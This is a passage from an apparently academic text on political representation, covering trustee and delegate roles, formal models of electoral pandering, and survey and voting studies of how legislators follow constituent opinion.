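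This complicates Rehfeld's distinction between sources of judgment. Assembly members use their own judgment, as trustees do, but people trust them because their judgment is ordinary, whereas Burke expected a member of Parliament to judge better than his voters. An indicative representative may also stop being typical. A legislator who was much like her neighbors when they elected her has spent ten years among other legislators by the time of the hospital vote, and the threat of losing office may be the main thing still keeping her in touch with her neighbors.

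### Why a re-election race can distort judgment

Rehfeld's choices are conceptually separate, but in practice a sanction can change whose judgment a representative relies on. Political scientists and economists have studied this with formal models, in which they specify the players and what each one wants and knows, then work out what each would do given what the others do. Much of this work concerns pandering, which means choosing a popular policy while believing that another would serve people better.

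In a leading 2001 model by Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, an executive, such as a president, chooses between two policies, and voters then choose between the executive and a challenger. Everyone wants the policy that works. The executive has private information about which policy that is, and competent executives have better information than incompetent ones. Voters know only which policy seems more likely to work, and they may or may not learn the outcome before they vote. They re-elect an executive who seems more competent than the challenger.

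A hypothetical example shows how pandering arises. Suppose voters know there is a 60 percent chance that keeping the local hospitals open is the better policy. Competent executives always know which policy is better, while less competent ones get it right 70 percent of the time. If all of them follow their evidence, competent executives keep the hospitals open in 60 percent of cases and less competent ones in 54 percent, because errors push their choices closer to even. Keeping the hospitals open is therefore slight evidence of competence. Voters who initially gave the executive a 50 percent chance of being competent would raise that to about 53 percent if she kept the hospitals open and lower it to about 47 percent if she closed them. Against a challenger whom they give a 50 percent chance of being competent, she wins in the first case and loses in the second.

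Suppose a less competent executive has evidence favoring closure that is about 61 percent likely to be right. She wins if she keeps the hospitals open, unless voters learn in time that this was a mistake, and loses if she closes them, unless voters learn in time that she was right. As long as voters take her choice at face value, closing the hospitals is better for her career only if voters have more than an 82 percent chance of learning in time whether she chose correctly. An account of Shotts's work by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2011) calls this an "asymmetric burden of proof", in which the popular choice needs less vindication than the unpopular one.

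In this example, less competent executives can't all pander. If they all kept the hospitals open, only competent ones would ever close them, and voters would start to read closure as a sign of competence. Canes-Wrone and colleagues also found that an executive can sometimes improve her chances of re-election with an unpopular policy that is in the public interest, or even with one that is bad for voters. An executive who is far behind might gamble on such a policy if she needs a conspicuous success to win.

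The result depends on voters using policy choices to judge competence before they know the outcomes, and on the race being close enough for those choices to matter. A president who is certain to win or lose can follow the evidence without changing the outcome of the election. Canes-Wrone and Shotts later found a similar pattern among American presidents. Newswise quotes them as writing that presidents with approval ratings well above or well below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the model but doesn't establish it, since unpopular positions may have caused a very unpopular president's low ratings.

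Electoral pressure can also distort debate within a legislature. *Individual accountability, collective decision-making* models several politicians, each answerable to a different constituency, who have private evidence about the best policy and discuss it before deciding. Under some conditions they have an electoral reason to misreport their evidence so that colleagues will adopt the popular policy. Burke relied on debate to bring out facts that voters in Bristol didn't have. If members misreport their evidence because they fear the next election, debate is a less reliable source of facts than he supposed, and members who don't want to pander may unknowingly vote for the wrong policy.

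### When officials should not face re-election

Executives and voters in the 2001 model want the same thing. In *The Politician and the Judge*, the economists Maskin and Tirole asked what happens when voters can't be sure of that. Their model has two periods, with a choice between two actions in each. All voters would prefer the same action if they knew enough, but they know only that one action, the popular one, is best with probability *p*. An official knows which is best. With probability *c* she shares the voters' preferences, and otherwise she prefers the opposite action. Voters don't know which kind they have.

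Officials get satisfaction, *G*, from taking the action they prefer, which Maskin and Tirole call a legacy motive, and a further benefit, *R*, from being in office. They discount future benefits by a factor β. Suppose an official prefers the unpopular action but will lose her seat if she takes it. If she panders, she gives up *G* now, and if she follows her own preference, she gives up future benefits worth β(*G* + *R*) to her today. She panders when β(*G* + *R*) is larger than *G*, that is, when she wants to stay in office badly enough.

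Maskin and Tirole compared decisions made by referendum, by a "politician" who faces re-election, and by a "judge", meaning any official whom voters can't remove. The table gives their formulas for the expected number of right decisions out of two under each arrangement. The last column shows the results for *p* = 0.6 and *c* = 0.7, values chosen for this text.

| Who decides | Formula | Right decisions out of two |
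|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.20 |
| Judge | 2*c* | 1.40 |
| Politician who wants office badly, when voters learn nothing in time | *p* + *c* | 1.30 |
| Politician who cares more about her own preferred action, when voters learn nothing in time | *c*[1 + *c* + 2*p*(1 − *c*)] | 1.44 |
| Politician who wants office badly, when voters are likely enough to learn the result in time | 1 + *c* | 1.70 |

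A politician who badly wants office, and whose voters learn nothing before the election, panders in the first period and follows her own preference in the second, when she faces no further election. Her score is the average of the referendum's and the judge's, so one of them always scores at least as high. Voters learn nothing about her from her first-period choice, because officials with either set of preferences take the popular action. A politician who cares more about her preferred action behaves just like a judge, but voters learn something from her choice and can replace her, which accounts for the extra 0.04.

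The arrangement looks best when voters are likely enough to find out how the first decision turned out. Officials then choose the best action regardless of their own preferences, because they expect voters to know the result by the election. Maskin and Tirole call this "forward-looking pandering", and it resembles what Mansbridge called anticipatory representation. So sanctions don't always favor the voters' current opinions. If the hospital figures will be public within a year, the fear of losing office might lead even a legislator who dislikes the district to do what is good for it.

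The case for leaving a decision to an unelected judge is strongest when voters know little about the question, when good information is expensive, and when results take a long time to appear. A politician who will do the popular thing anyway has little reason to pay for research, though she may pay for polls. Maskin and Tirole therefore suggest leaving technical decisions to appointed officials. They would give the most important decisions to elected ones, because an official choosing whether to go to war, for example, cares more about her legacy and is less likely to pander. They also see a use for independent auditors, who make voters more likely to learn the truth. The auditors shouldn't face election, since they might then pander as well.

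Protecting minorities is another reason to let judges decide some questions. In a variant of the model, the majority and the minority each know which action they prefer, and the question is which action is better for everyone taken together. A referendum works well if the majority should nearly always prevail, a judge is best if the popular action is quite likely to do the minority great harm, and elected politicians are best in intermediate cases. Maskin and Tirole read the US Constitution as a way of moving decisions to the courts when a minority's rights are at stake. Their argument supports the distinction Burke drew when he defended the law on Catholics, but it rests on adding up gains and losses, whereas Burke thought that voters had no right to oppress anyone.

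The results depend heavily on the assumptions that officials are perfectly informed, that officials whose preferences differ from voters' want exactly the opposite, and that judges come from the same pool as politicians. Maskin and Tirole say that a milder difference in preferences would not change the pattern of results. They acknowledge the last assumption and suggest studying how governments nominate judges. In practice, a party that can appoint a judge for life has a strong reason to choose a loyal one, which would lower *c*. The evidence they cite is mixed. One study found more employment-discrimination charges in states with elected judges, which may mean that those judges pander, but other work suggests that elected judges are more independent than appointed ones.

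Defenders of instructions can reject the model's standard as well as its assumptions. Maskin and Tirole take the view of George Clymer, who said in 1787 that a representative is "appointed to think for and not with his constituents". They count only right decisions, so they give no weight to voters getting their way. John Page, who thought that representatives exercise power belonging to the voters, would have wanted voters' wishes to count even when they chose badly.

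### Competence or shared ideology

Voters in the 2001 model look for competence, and voters in Maskin and Tirole's model look for an official who shares their preferences. In practice, voters care about both. *Delegates or trustees* (Fox and Shotts 2009) models politicians who vary in competence and in policy preferences. Politicians know their own preferences and have better information than voters, who have to infer both qualities from what politicians do and weigh one against the other.

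Voters encourage politicians to act as trustees when they care more about competence, and as delegates when they care more about shared ideology. Suppose a legislator votes to close local hospitals. Voters looking for shared ideology may infer that she puts saving money above local services, so she is safer voting no. Voters looking for competence may instead infer that she knows something they don't, so she can act on good evidence if she has it.

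Fox and Shotts found that voters are most likely to select for competence when there is little doubt about politicians' policy preferences, even if voters do not share those preferences. If everyone in a district already knows that their legislator is more conservative than they are, they learn nothing new about her from another conservative vote and can consider whether she was right. A legislator whose views are unknown risks more by casting an unpopular vote, even if she privately agrees with her voters about nearly everything.

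This result depends on voters treating each vote as evidence about the representative who cast it, and on their ability to separate the two qualities. It may explain why some politicians with firm, well-known opinions seem to have more freedom than cautious ones. It also gives voters a reason to want candidates to be frank about their ideology, whatever voters think of that ideology, because frankness makes it easier to judge how well candidates decide.

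### A worked example

Suppose that majority opinion in a district is right about what would be good for the district 60 percent of the time. A delegate who follows it is then right equally often. Suppose also that a trustee who shares the constituents' aim serves them 90 percent of the time, since even well-informed people make mistakes, and that a trustee with an opposed aim serves them only 10 percent of the time.

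Let *c* be the chance that the trustee shares the constituents' aim. The trustee then serves them with probability 0.9*c* + 0.1(1 − *c*) = 0.1 + 0.8*c*, which is more than the delegate's 0.6 when *c* is more than 0.625. So constituents do better to let their representative decide if they are at least two-thirds sure that she wants what is good for them, but they should want a delegate if they think the chance is only 50 percent. If the trustee had perfect information, the threshold would fall to 60 percent, the point at which Maskin and Tirole's judge does better than their referendum for the same public.

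The threshold depends on what an opposed trustee does. Few legislators want the opposite of what is good for their district on every question. Suppose a trustee with different aims still serves the constituents half the time, because the aims often coincide, and the other numbers stay the same. The trustee's chance becomes 0.5 + 0.4*c*, and she does better than the delegate when *c* is more than 0.25. People who disagree about trustees may therefore disagree more about how much damage opposed politicians do than about how many of them there are.

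An election can also change *c*. With the original numbers, constituents who start out 60 percent sure of their representative are not quite sure enough to want a trustee. If she votes as she thinks best and the majority happens to agree with her, they should become about 67 percent sure, which is enough. But if she votes with the majority to keep her seat, they learn nothing about her aims and remain 60 percent sure. The threat of removal makes a trustee behave better in the short run, but it also makes it harder for constituents to find out whether she deserves to be one.

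The example assumes that a delegate knows what the majority thinks, though legislators often misread it, and that people's opinions would be the same whatever their representative told them. A trustee who explained the survival figures might raise the 60 percent, and then a delegate would do better too. The example also assumes that each question has an answer that is right for the whole district, which is doubtful when families near the main road gain and pensioners in the villages lose. Finally, it counts every mistake equally. A trustee who is right nine times out of ten may still be a poor choice if the tenth decision is irreversible, such as demolishing the hospitals, and the district can correct a delegate's more frequent mistakes at its next meeting.

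## What legislators and citizens say about the representative's role

Formal models can show when constituents would do better with a trustee, but not whether legislators and voters think about representation in these terms. Pollsters and political scientists have been asking them about this since before the Second World War.

### Interviews in four American legislatures

In 1957 Eulau and colleagues interviewed all of New Jersey's state legislators, 94 percent of those in California and Ohio, and 91 percent of those in Tennessee. Each interview lasted about two hours. The interviews also covered topics including parties, pressure groups and the workings of the legislature, according to the archive record, Wahlke and Eulau's *Legislative Behavior Study, 1957* (1992). The interviews led to the 1959 article and to a 1962 book, *The Legislative System*.

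Legislators answered an open-ended question about the representative's role. The researchers split each answer into separate statements and sorted them by content. Statements about how to decide on a bill showed the legislator's style, and statements about the purpose of the job showed the focus, which in a state legislature means the district or the whole state. A legislator who wanted better roads for the county and voted by personal conviction would count as a trustee who serves the district.

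Burke had described two kinds of representative, the trustee and the delegate, but many legislators gave answers that mixed the two, so Eulau and colleagues added a third type, the politico. Cooper and Richardson report that trustees outnumbered delegates in the 1962 book and in most later studies of American legislators.

Style and focus were classified from different statements, so either could vary without the other. Focus, meaning whether legislators put the district or the state first, differed between competitive and one-party districts, both inside and outside metropolitan areas.

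An open question avoids suggesting answers to legislators, but it records only what they happened to mention. The researchers had to leave out legislators whose answers they could not classify, which would include anyone who talked about roads but never said how to decide on a bill. The trustee category was also broad. It included people who stressed traditional moral values, such as following one's conscience, and this kind of answer appeared in 28 percent of cases in Ohio but only 8 percent in New Jersey.

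Cooper and Richardson suggest that legislators may also prefer to sound like trustees because they like to appear decisive and principled. They also offer a more innocent explanation, that most citizens know little about what a state legislature does, so on many bills there may be no constituents' wishes to follow.

A legislator's professed role is only one possible influence on behavior. Janda (1961), in *Democratic Theory and Legislative Behavior*, reported interviews with 240 candidates for the Indiana legislature and separated their ideas about the job from their wish for re-election. Both were associated with differences in candidates' attitudes and perceptions. A sincere trustee may therefore still follow the polls to keep a seat, and whether professed roles predict votes is a separate question. Philip Converse and Roy Pierce, who studied representation in France, doubted that pure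 trustees or delegates exist. They imagined scoring each legislator's record from 0, for always ignoring the district's wishes, to 1, for always following them. They expected few scores below 0.30 or above 0.70, which would make nearly everyone a politico.

### What Dutch MPs said about the question

Andeweg and Thomassen had unusually good data for testing the three categories. In several studies since 1968, researchers had tried to interview all 150 members of the Dutch lower house, and on average 88 percent took part. From 1972 on, the researchers asked whether MPs should vote according to their party's voters' views or their own. The table shows the answers in percent.

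| | 1972 | 1979 | 1990 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | 7 | 7 | 10 | 21 |
| Politicos ("it depends") | 22 | 29 | 34 | 40 |
| Trustees | 71 | 64 | 56 | 40 |

By 2001 two MPs in five would not choose between the options, and some who did choose objected to the question. One called it "a silly question" and another said that "it does not work that way". Andeweg and Thomassen concluded that they learned little from the categories about how voters and representatives relate to each other. This may be too harsh, because the share of trustees fell by almost half in thirty years and the share of delegates tripled. Something changed, even if it was only what MPs thought was acceptable to say to an interviewer.

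Andeweg and Thomassen proposed two other questions, which MPs and voters answered. The first, about direction, was whether politicians should mainly translate citizens' views into policy (representation from below) or seek support for their own party's views (representation from above). The second, about control, was whether elections are mainly for politicians to present plans or to account for what they have done.

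The answers combine into four modes, which Andeweg and Thomassen call delegation, authorization, responsiveness and accountability. Suppose a party is deciding what to do about small hospitals. Under delegation, it promises to keep them open because voters want that. Under authorization, it proposes closing them and asks voters to agree. Under responsiveness, it says nothing in the campaign and watches the polls for fear of the next election. Under accountability, it closes them and defends the results at that election. "Authorization" and "responsiveness" usually have broader meanings elsewhere. The table shows how many Dutch MPs in 2001 and voters in 2003 preferred each mode.

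| | Elections are for presenting plans | Elections are for accounting for the past |
|---|---|---|
| **From below** | 19% of MPs, 52% of voters | 15% of MPs, 25% of voters |
| **From above** | 44% of MPs, 18% of voters | 21% of MPs, 5% of voters |

MPs and voters mostly agreed that elections are about the future, but two-thirds of MPs favored representation from above, while between 76 and 85 percent of voters in three surveys favored representation from below. Andeweg and Thomassen suggested that this gap might help explain why voters lose confidence in politicians. Their evidence for this is thin, because satisfaction with Dutch democracy ranged only from 79 to 88 percent across groups of voters who preferred different modes of representation, and the differences were not statistically significant.

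The new questions had problems too. On the second one, 28 percent of MPs refused to choose, and several said that a party's record and its plans are inseparable. Andeweg and Thomassen thought that voters had real and fairly stable attitudes, because 75 percent of those interviewed in both 2002 and 2003 gave the same answer about direction. But one option was the choice of more than three-quarters of all voters in both years, so about 65 percent would have matched even if each person's two answers had been unrelated. Many individual voters probably had no settled view, though the gap between MPs and voters is too large and too consistent for this to explain it.

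Andeweg and Thomassen also reported that an MP's answer to the old trustee-or-delegate question was not significantly related to the mode of representation the MP preferred. This is weaker evidence against a link than it seems, because the association was about as strong as the one between mode and party ideology, which they did count as a finding. Comparing delegates with trustees leaves out the many politicos, so the comparison covered fewer MPs, and a larger parliament might have shown a link.

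The new categories did correlate with how MPs spent their time. MPs who favored representation from below and thought elections were about the past spent about 19 hours a week with citizens and social organizations, compared with about 11 for those who favored representation from above and thought elections were about plans. The first figure is rough because that group had only about sixteen MPs.

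### How institutions change the role legislators claim

Legislators' ideas about their role might come from personal conviction or from the rules under which they win and lose office. Cooper and Richardson tested this in 2003 by mailing a survey to 1,176 legislators in eight American states, and 42 percent replied. Legislators placed themselves on a scale from 1, for a delegate who "votes strictly on the preferences of the voters", to 7, for a trustee who uses "his or her own best judgment". The average was about 5. The wording may have raised it a little, since few people want to do anything "strictly" and most like to think they have good judgment.

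Legislators from districts that elect several members at once were more likely to call themselves trustees than those from single-member districts. Cooper and Richardson argue that a candidate in a two-seat race can win with a loyal minority of voters and so has less need to please the political middle of the district. Voters also know these members less well.

The other rule, a limit on how many terms a legislator may serve, had no clear effect on legislators as a whole. Newcomers leaned towards the delegate role in states without term limits, but this tendency almost disappeared in states with them. This runs against the hopes of supporters, who wanted term limits to bring legislators closer to the people. It fits the economists' models, in which officials who can't win another term have less reason to do what is popular.

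The evidence on multimember districts is weaker. In the four states that had them, only the lower house used them, so the comparison may partly reflect differences between the two chambers. Cooper and Richardson also calculated their margins of error by grouping legislators into only three types of legislature, too few for that method to be reliable.

Cooper and Richardson also asked how often legislators held office hours for the public. They estimated that a pure delegate had a 67 percent chance of holding them at least weekly, compared with 43 percent for a pure trustee. So the role legislators claim is related to how they behave. But legislators can hold office hours without doing what their visitors ask. Burke wanted members to stay in the closest contact with their constituents, so a trustee who never sees them fails his standard.

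### Citizens in eight European countries

Early polls in the United States mostly suggested that the public wanted delegates. Eulau and colleagues cite four from the 1930s and 1940s. In three, between 61 and 66 percent said that a member of Congress should vote as the people in the district feel, but in the fourth only 37 percent did. The pollsters used several versions of the question. For example, one asked about voting in general, while another asked about cases in which the member disagreed with most of the district.

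Martini and Marzi used a January 2025 YouGov survey of adults in Belgium, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom. It asked what MPs should do when their own opinion on an issue differs from that of their party's voters. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 10, with low numbers for following those voters and high numbers for relying on the MP's own judgment. After the researchers excluded people who had rushed through the survey, about 15,200 respondents remained, of whom about 13,700 answered this question.

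Martini and Marzi counted answers from 0 to 4 as leaning towards the delegate (42 percent) and answers from 6 to 10 as leaning towards the trustee (43 percent). The other 15 percent chose the midpoint. Martini and Marzi treated them as preferring a politico, but some may have had no opinion. The answers clustered at both ends of the scale as well as in the middle, so the even split does not mean that most Europeans are moderates on the question.

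Countries differed a good deal, with no obvious geographical or institutional pattern. The delegate was ahead in Belgium, with 51.6 percent, and in Norway, France and Poland. The trustee was ahead in the United Kingdom, with 56.3 percent, and in Italy and Hungary, while Germans split almost evenly.

The British result is surprising because earlier research had found more support for delegates there. The wording probably explains part of the difference. Each British MP represents a district where many constituents voted for someone else. A respondent who wants the MP to follow the district, but not only the party's voters, might well choose the trustee on this scale.

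Satisfaction with democracy had the strongest association with people's answers. Other things being equal, the most satisfied people placed themselves about one point closer to the trustee end than the least satisfied. This association was weaker in Hungary, Norway and the United Kingdom. Voters for populist parties were about 0.6 points closer to the delegate end than voters for mainstream parties, a gap that was fairly consistent across countries. Answers typically varied by more than three points around the average, so neither factor explains much of the variation between people.

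Martini and Marzi expected educated and politically interested people to want delegates, reasoning that they would insist on having their own views followed. They found the opposite, though the effects were small. They also expected voters for governing parties to give MPs more freedom than opposition voters do, but found no real difference.

The survey took place at one time, so it can't establish whether dissatisfaction with the political system leads people to prefer delegates to trustees, and Martini and Marzi make no causal claim. Dissatisfaction could have that effect, because constituents who doubt that representatives share their aims have good reason to want more control over them. But people who already want delegates may become dissatisfied because their MPs behave like trustees. Respondents also came from a panel of volunteers, not a random sample. Quotas made them resemble the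 population in age, sex, region and education, but people who sign up for surveys may still have unusual opinions about politics.

### How people judge a vote against public opinion

Answers to a general question may not show how people react when a representative defies public opinion. Doherty compared the two in a 2010 internet survey of about 1,500 Americans. He divided them at random into four groups and asked each group about a different conflict.

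Doherty asked one group to choose between what people in the district want and what the representative thinks is best for the district, and 43 percent leaned towards the representative's judgment. When another group answered the same question about the country, 51 percent did. The other two groups chose between the district and the country. When the choice was between what people in each place want, 37 percent leaned towards the country, compared with 68 percent when it was between what the representative thought best for each. Many Americans therefore pair the delegate with the district and the trustee with the nation, much as Burke did.

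A few minutes later, Doherty described a member of Congress voting on a real bill to cap carbon emissions and fund research on renewable energy. In one version, 60 percent of the district supported the bill and the member thought it would be bad for the district. Other versions reversed the opinions or replaced the district with the country. Doherty also randomly varied the member's vote. People then rated the member's performance and how likely they would be to vote for him, and Doherty combined the two answers into a score from 0 to 100.

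Members who overrode the district's opinion scored about 10 points lower than members who followed it, and those who overrode national opinion scored about 8 points lower. Respondents' agreement with the vote mattered much more, raising scores by almost 30 points. The half of respondents who had most favored independent judgment neither rewarded nor clearly punished a member for using it.

The penalty for overriding the district came mostly from people who disliked the vote. It was about 18 points among them, compared with about 4 points among people who agreed with the vote, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

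Doherty's estimates show roughly what this means for a legislator. Suppose 60 percent of a district opposes a bill. If its member votes no, the majority gives an average score of about 64 and the minority about 43, or 56 overall. If the member votes yes out of personal conviction, the majority gives about 25 and the minority about 61, or 39 overall. About a quarter of that difference arises because a vote against the majority disappoints more people, and it would remain even if nobody cared whether legislators acted as delegates or trustees. The rest is the extra penalty for defying the district.

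Doherty concluded that following constituents' preferences is the safest strategy for members of Congress who want to keep their seats. The experiment supports that for cases like the one it described, but the description was short, covered one bill, and left out the member's party. The member's only explanation was that he thought the bill good or bad. Pitkin's standard requires representatives to explain votes against their constituents' wishes, and Doherty cites research suggesting that explanations can change how people react. The penalty might be smaller for a legislator who had held public meetings and published the evidence.

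### What stated preferences can settle

A person may want a delegate because they think the people ought to control what is done in their name, or because they expect a delegate to vote for policies they like. *Delegate, Trustee, or Personal* (*American Politics Research*, April 2026), an American study of whether voters value democracy for its own sake, warns that questions about delegates and trustees can confuse these two reasons. Someone committed to popular control should object when a member defies public opinion, even if they favor the resulting law. In Doherty's results, then, supporters of the energy vote who did not mind a member's defiance of public opinion were probably not committed to that principle, at least not on that bill. Opponents of the vote may have been committed to it, or they may just have found another reason to complain.

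Suppose a survey could isolate people's views on the principle and found that most people in a district wanted their representative to be a trustee. Defenders of delegates would have to take this seriously, because they hold that representatives should do what constituents want, and these constituents want the representative to decide. A majority for delegates would put less pressure on Burke's followers, who could respect it as an opinion without treating it as binding, since on Burke's account voters can neither give a member's judgment nor take it away. Such surveys therefore can't settle the dispute without first assuming that constituents' wishes decide the matter.

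Legislators' descriptions of their role are even weaker evidence of how representatives should act. Most American legislators may claim to be trustees because independent judgment produces better laws, because the role sounds better, or because it excuses them from listening to constituents. Janda complained in 1961 that political scientists' advice on how representatives ought to act poorly described how they do act. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of inferring how they ought to act from how they do, since a common practice may be a bad one.

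Candidates can help voters, though, by saying before an election which role they would take. A candidate who says "I will vote against you if the evidence is strong enough" gives people a chance to choose someone else. If they elect her anyway, they have less reason to complain when she does it. The statement needs to be fairly specific, since nearly every candidate promises both to listen and to lead.

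Facts about citizens also matter to the argument, but they do not settle it. Janda observed in the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences that people had argued about the representative's proper role for nearly two centuries with little information on what constituents know about the issues or how their opinions reach the legislature. If most residents of the hospital district had never seen the survival figures, that would strengthen the case for a legislator who votes against their wishes, but it would not show whether the legislator should decide for them or first make sure they see the figures.

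General preferences about representation are least useful for predicting how citizens will react to a particular vote. Someone who chooses 8 on the European scale may still be furious about a hospital closure, and Doherty's results suggest that many would be. A legislator can reasonably take the 43 percent who lean towards trustees as a sign that independent judgment is widely acceptable, but not as permission to close hospitals, because respondents were not considering hospital closures when they answered.

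## Whether legislators know and follow their constituents' opinions

Whether a legislator calls herself a delegate or a trustee doesn't show how closely her votes match her district's opinions, because a delegate may misread the district and a trustee may happen to agree with it. Researchers therefore have to measure constituents' opinions and legislators' votes separately and compare them. Warren Miller and Donald Stokes of the University of Michigan made the best-known early attempt after the 1958 congressional election.

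### Four measurements in 116 districts

Miller and Stokes (1963), in *Constituency Influence in Congress*, studied 116 US House districts. In each one, interviewers questioned the sitting member, any challenger and a sample of constituents. The interviews and House voting records showed what constituents thought, what the member thought, what the member believed constituents thought, and how the member had voted.

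Most constituents knew almost nothing about particular bills, so Miller and Stokes compared broad attitudes toward social welfare (such as public housing and aid to education), American involvement abroad (such as foreign aid and sending troops), and federal action to protect the civil rights of Black Americans. In each area they ranked members and districts from least to most favorable and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means that a district's opinion does not help predict its member's position.

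| Correlation between | Social welfare | Foreign involvement | Civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| District opinion and the member's votes | about 0.3 | −0.09 | 0.57 |
| District opinion and the member's own view | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.39 |
| District opinion and what the member believed it to be | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| The member's own view and belief about the district, taken together, and the member's votes | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

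Members mostly voted in line with their own views and what they believed their district wanted, but those views and beliefs matched the district's actual opinions less closely.

Miller and Stokes described two ways for a district to control its member. It can elect someone who shares its views, so that the member does what it wants by following personal conviction. Or the member can find out what the district wants and do it to win re-election. They did not count voluntary obedience as control, so they left out members who obey the district because they think representatives should. But their figures cannot distinguish these members from those who fear defeat, because both act on what they believe the district wants.

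On civil rights, members' beliefs about the district accounted for more than twice as much of the link between district opinion and votes as their own views did, even under the assumptions least favorable to this explanation. On social welfare, members' own views counted for twice as much as their beliefs about the district. On foreign policy, some members voted as the administration advised, whatever they or their districts thought. For those members, the correlation of 0.6 in the bottom row of the table fell to 0.2.

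Miller and Stokes concluded that different models of representation fit different policy areas. On civil rights, members came closest to being instructed delegates. Representation on social welfare was closer to a system of responsible parties, in which national parties offer programs and each district chooses between them. A voter who knew only a candidate's party could make a fair guess at the candidate's position on welfare. Representation on foreign policy looked a little like Burke's model, because members did not take their opinions from the district, but many of them relied on the president's judgment instead of using their own as Burke wanted.

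### Whether voters notice

A district controls its member only if voters take candidates' positions into account, and Miller and Stokes found little sign that they do. In districts with a contest between the two main parties, fewer than one constituent in five had read or heard anything about both candidates, and well over half had read or heard nothing about either. Fewer than 2 percent of people's comments about candidates concerned the candidates' positions in the three policy areas. Yet more than four-fifths of the members who faced an opponent thought their record and personal standing had strongly influenced the result.

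Members overestimated how visible they were partly because they mostly met people who wrote letters and came to meetings. But they had reason to worry about how voters saw them. Most people voted for their usual party, so a small shift could decide a close race, and a member could lose votes by giving an opponent a good issue. Brooks Hays, an Arkansas congressman, lost his seat in 1958 to a write-in candidate, Dale Alford, because voters thought Hays too moderate on civil rights. Everyone in the local sample who voted had heard of both men, though that was only thirteen people. Most southern members avoided such a defeat by voting as their districts expected on civil rights, which gave voters no reason to notice them.

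### Small samples and a later survey

Miller and Stokes interviewed fewer than 2,000 constituents across 116 districts, an average of about seventeen each. Knowing that this looked like a small sample, they compared the Democratic share of the vote in their district samples with the official results and found a correlation of 0.93. They warned against making too much of this result, because party voting varies so much between districts that the differences are easy to detect even with a few interviews.

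The problem is worse where districts are more alike. If people within a district typically differ from its average opinion by one point on some scale, an estimate of that average from seventeen interviews will typically be off by about a quarter of a point. If the true averages of different districts typically vary by 0.3 points, a real correlation of 0.5 between opinion and votes will appear as about 0.39. If they vary by only 0.1, it will appear as about 0.19. In 1958, opinion on civil rights probably differed far more between districts than opinion on foreign aid did, because the South and the North were so far apart on the issue. So the lack of a visible link between opinion and votes on foreign policy may partly reflect the small samples. Comparisons within one policy area are safer, because errors in measuring a district's opinion weaken both its link with the member's own view and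 its link with the member's beliefs about the district.

Later researchers had better data. *Constituency, Party, and Representation in Congress* (Page, Shapiro and colleagues, 1984) used census data and a 1978 national survey that had sampled people by congressional district. It found that members of Congress represented district opinion to a high degree on social welfare and, to the researchers' surprise, on women's issues, and nearly as much on racial issues. They represented it much less on law and order and on abortion. The stronger result for welfare is consistent with small samples having weakened the 1958 figure, but the parties and the country had also changed in twenty years.

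### When legislators act as delegates

The 1958 figures are averages over all members, so they can hide a strong link among some of them. In *The Delegate Theory of Representation* (1979), McCrone and Kuklinski reported that legislators voted as delegates on salient issues when they thought of themselves as delegates and their districts gave them consistent cues about what people wanted. If either condition failed, the pattern largely broke down.

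McCrone and Kuklinski's result suggests that the roles legislators claim in interviews have some value as predictors of their votes, and that constituents are partly responsible for whether legislators follow their wishes. If a district opposes closing its hospital in every poll and at every meeting, a willing delegate knows what to do. If the same people also vote for candidates who promise to cut the health budget, she can't follow them. The result does not prove that believing in the delegate role causes delegate voting, since legislators from like-minded districts may find it easier to hold that belief.

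In the more recent book *Representation in Congress*, Hill, Jordan and Hurley argue that the form of representation in Congress depends on the issue. They identify five forms, three of which are the delegate, the trustee and the responsible party. In the fourth, belief sharing, voters elect someone who already agrees with them. In the fifth, which party elites lead, voters take their opinions from party leaders.

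Hill and colleagues give the example of two bills to allow research on human embryonic stem cells under limited conditions, which Congress passed in 2006 and 2007 and President George W. Bush vetoed. Most members voted with their parties, which looks like responsible-party representation. But several leading Republicans supported one or both bills, so a single vote can involve more than one form of representation. A theory with five forms could explain almost any vote after the fact, so its value depends on predicting which issues will produce which form. Hill and colleagues tested its predictions and found support in every test.

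### How often votes match majority opinion

Matsusaka used referendums to measure how often legislators vote as most of their constituents would, which a correlation does not show. In these referendums, people vote on the same law that legislators have voted on, so the returns show the majority opinion in each district without a survey. Across 4,192 votes on 33 laws in ten states, legislators voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time. Voting at random would have matched the majority about 50 percent of the time.

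Legislators' own ideology explained their votes better than district opinion did. Matsusaka found no reliable link between legislators' agreement with their districts and competitive elections, term limits, media attention or party pressure. He took this as support for theories in which voters get the policies they want by choosing like-minded legislators, and as evidence against theories in which legislators follow opinion because they fear losing office. If so, Miller and Stokes's finding that members mainly followed their own views on social welfare may be closer to the usual pattern than their finding on civil rights.

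Some laws go to a referendum because people are angry about them, and voters decide after a campaign that legislators had not yet heard when they voted. Both facts could lower the measured agreement between legislators and voters, but other evidence gives similar figures. Ahler and Broockman, cited in Broockman and Skovron's *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), compared US House votes with survey data for 2008 to 2016. Democratic members voted with the majority of their constituents 69 percent of the time and Republicans 52 percent.

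### How accurately politicians read opinion

A delegate needs to know what constituents want, and so does a trustee who means to explain an unpopular vote. To test whether politicians know this, Broockman and Skovron surveyed about 1,800 candidates for state legislatures in October 2014, including 685 sitting members. They asked the candidates to estimate what percentage of people in their district agreed with each of several policies, then compared the estimates with the results of a survey that asked 56,200 Americans almost exactly the same questions.

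| Policy | Actual support (%) | Politicians' average estimate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks for all gun sales | 84 | 48 |
| A ban on assault rifles | 57 | 39 |
| Same-sex marriage | 57 | 50 |
| Abortion always available as a matter of choice | 55 | 46 |
| Legal status for undocumented immigrants who have worked and paid taxes | 46 | 37 |
| Letting employers refuse to cover birth control on religious grounds | 44 | 47 |
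| Letting police question anyone they think is in the country illegally | 38 | 50 |

Every error was in the conservative direction. Both Republicans and Democrats thought their districts were more conservative than they were, though Republicans made larger errors. The results were similar for sitting members, candidates in close races and candidates who went on to win.

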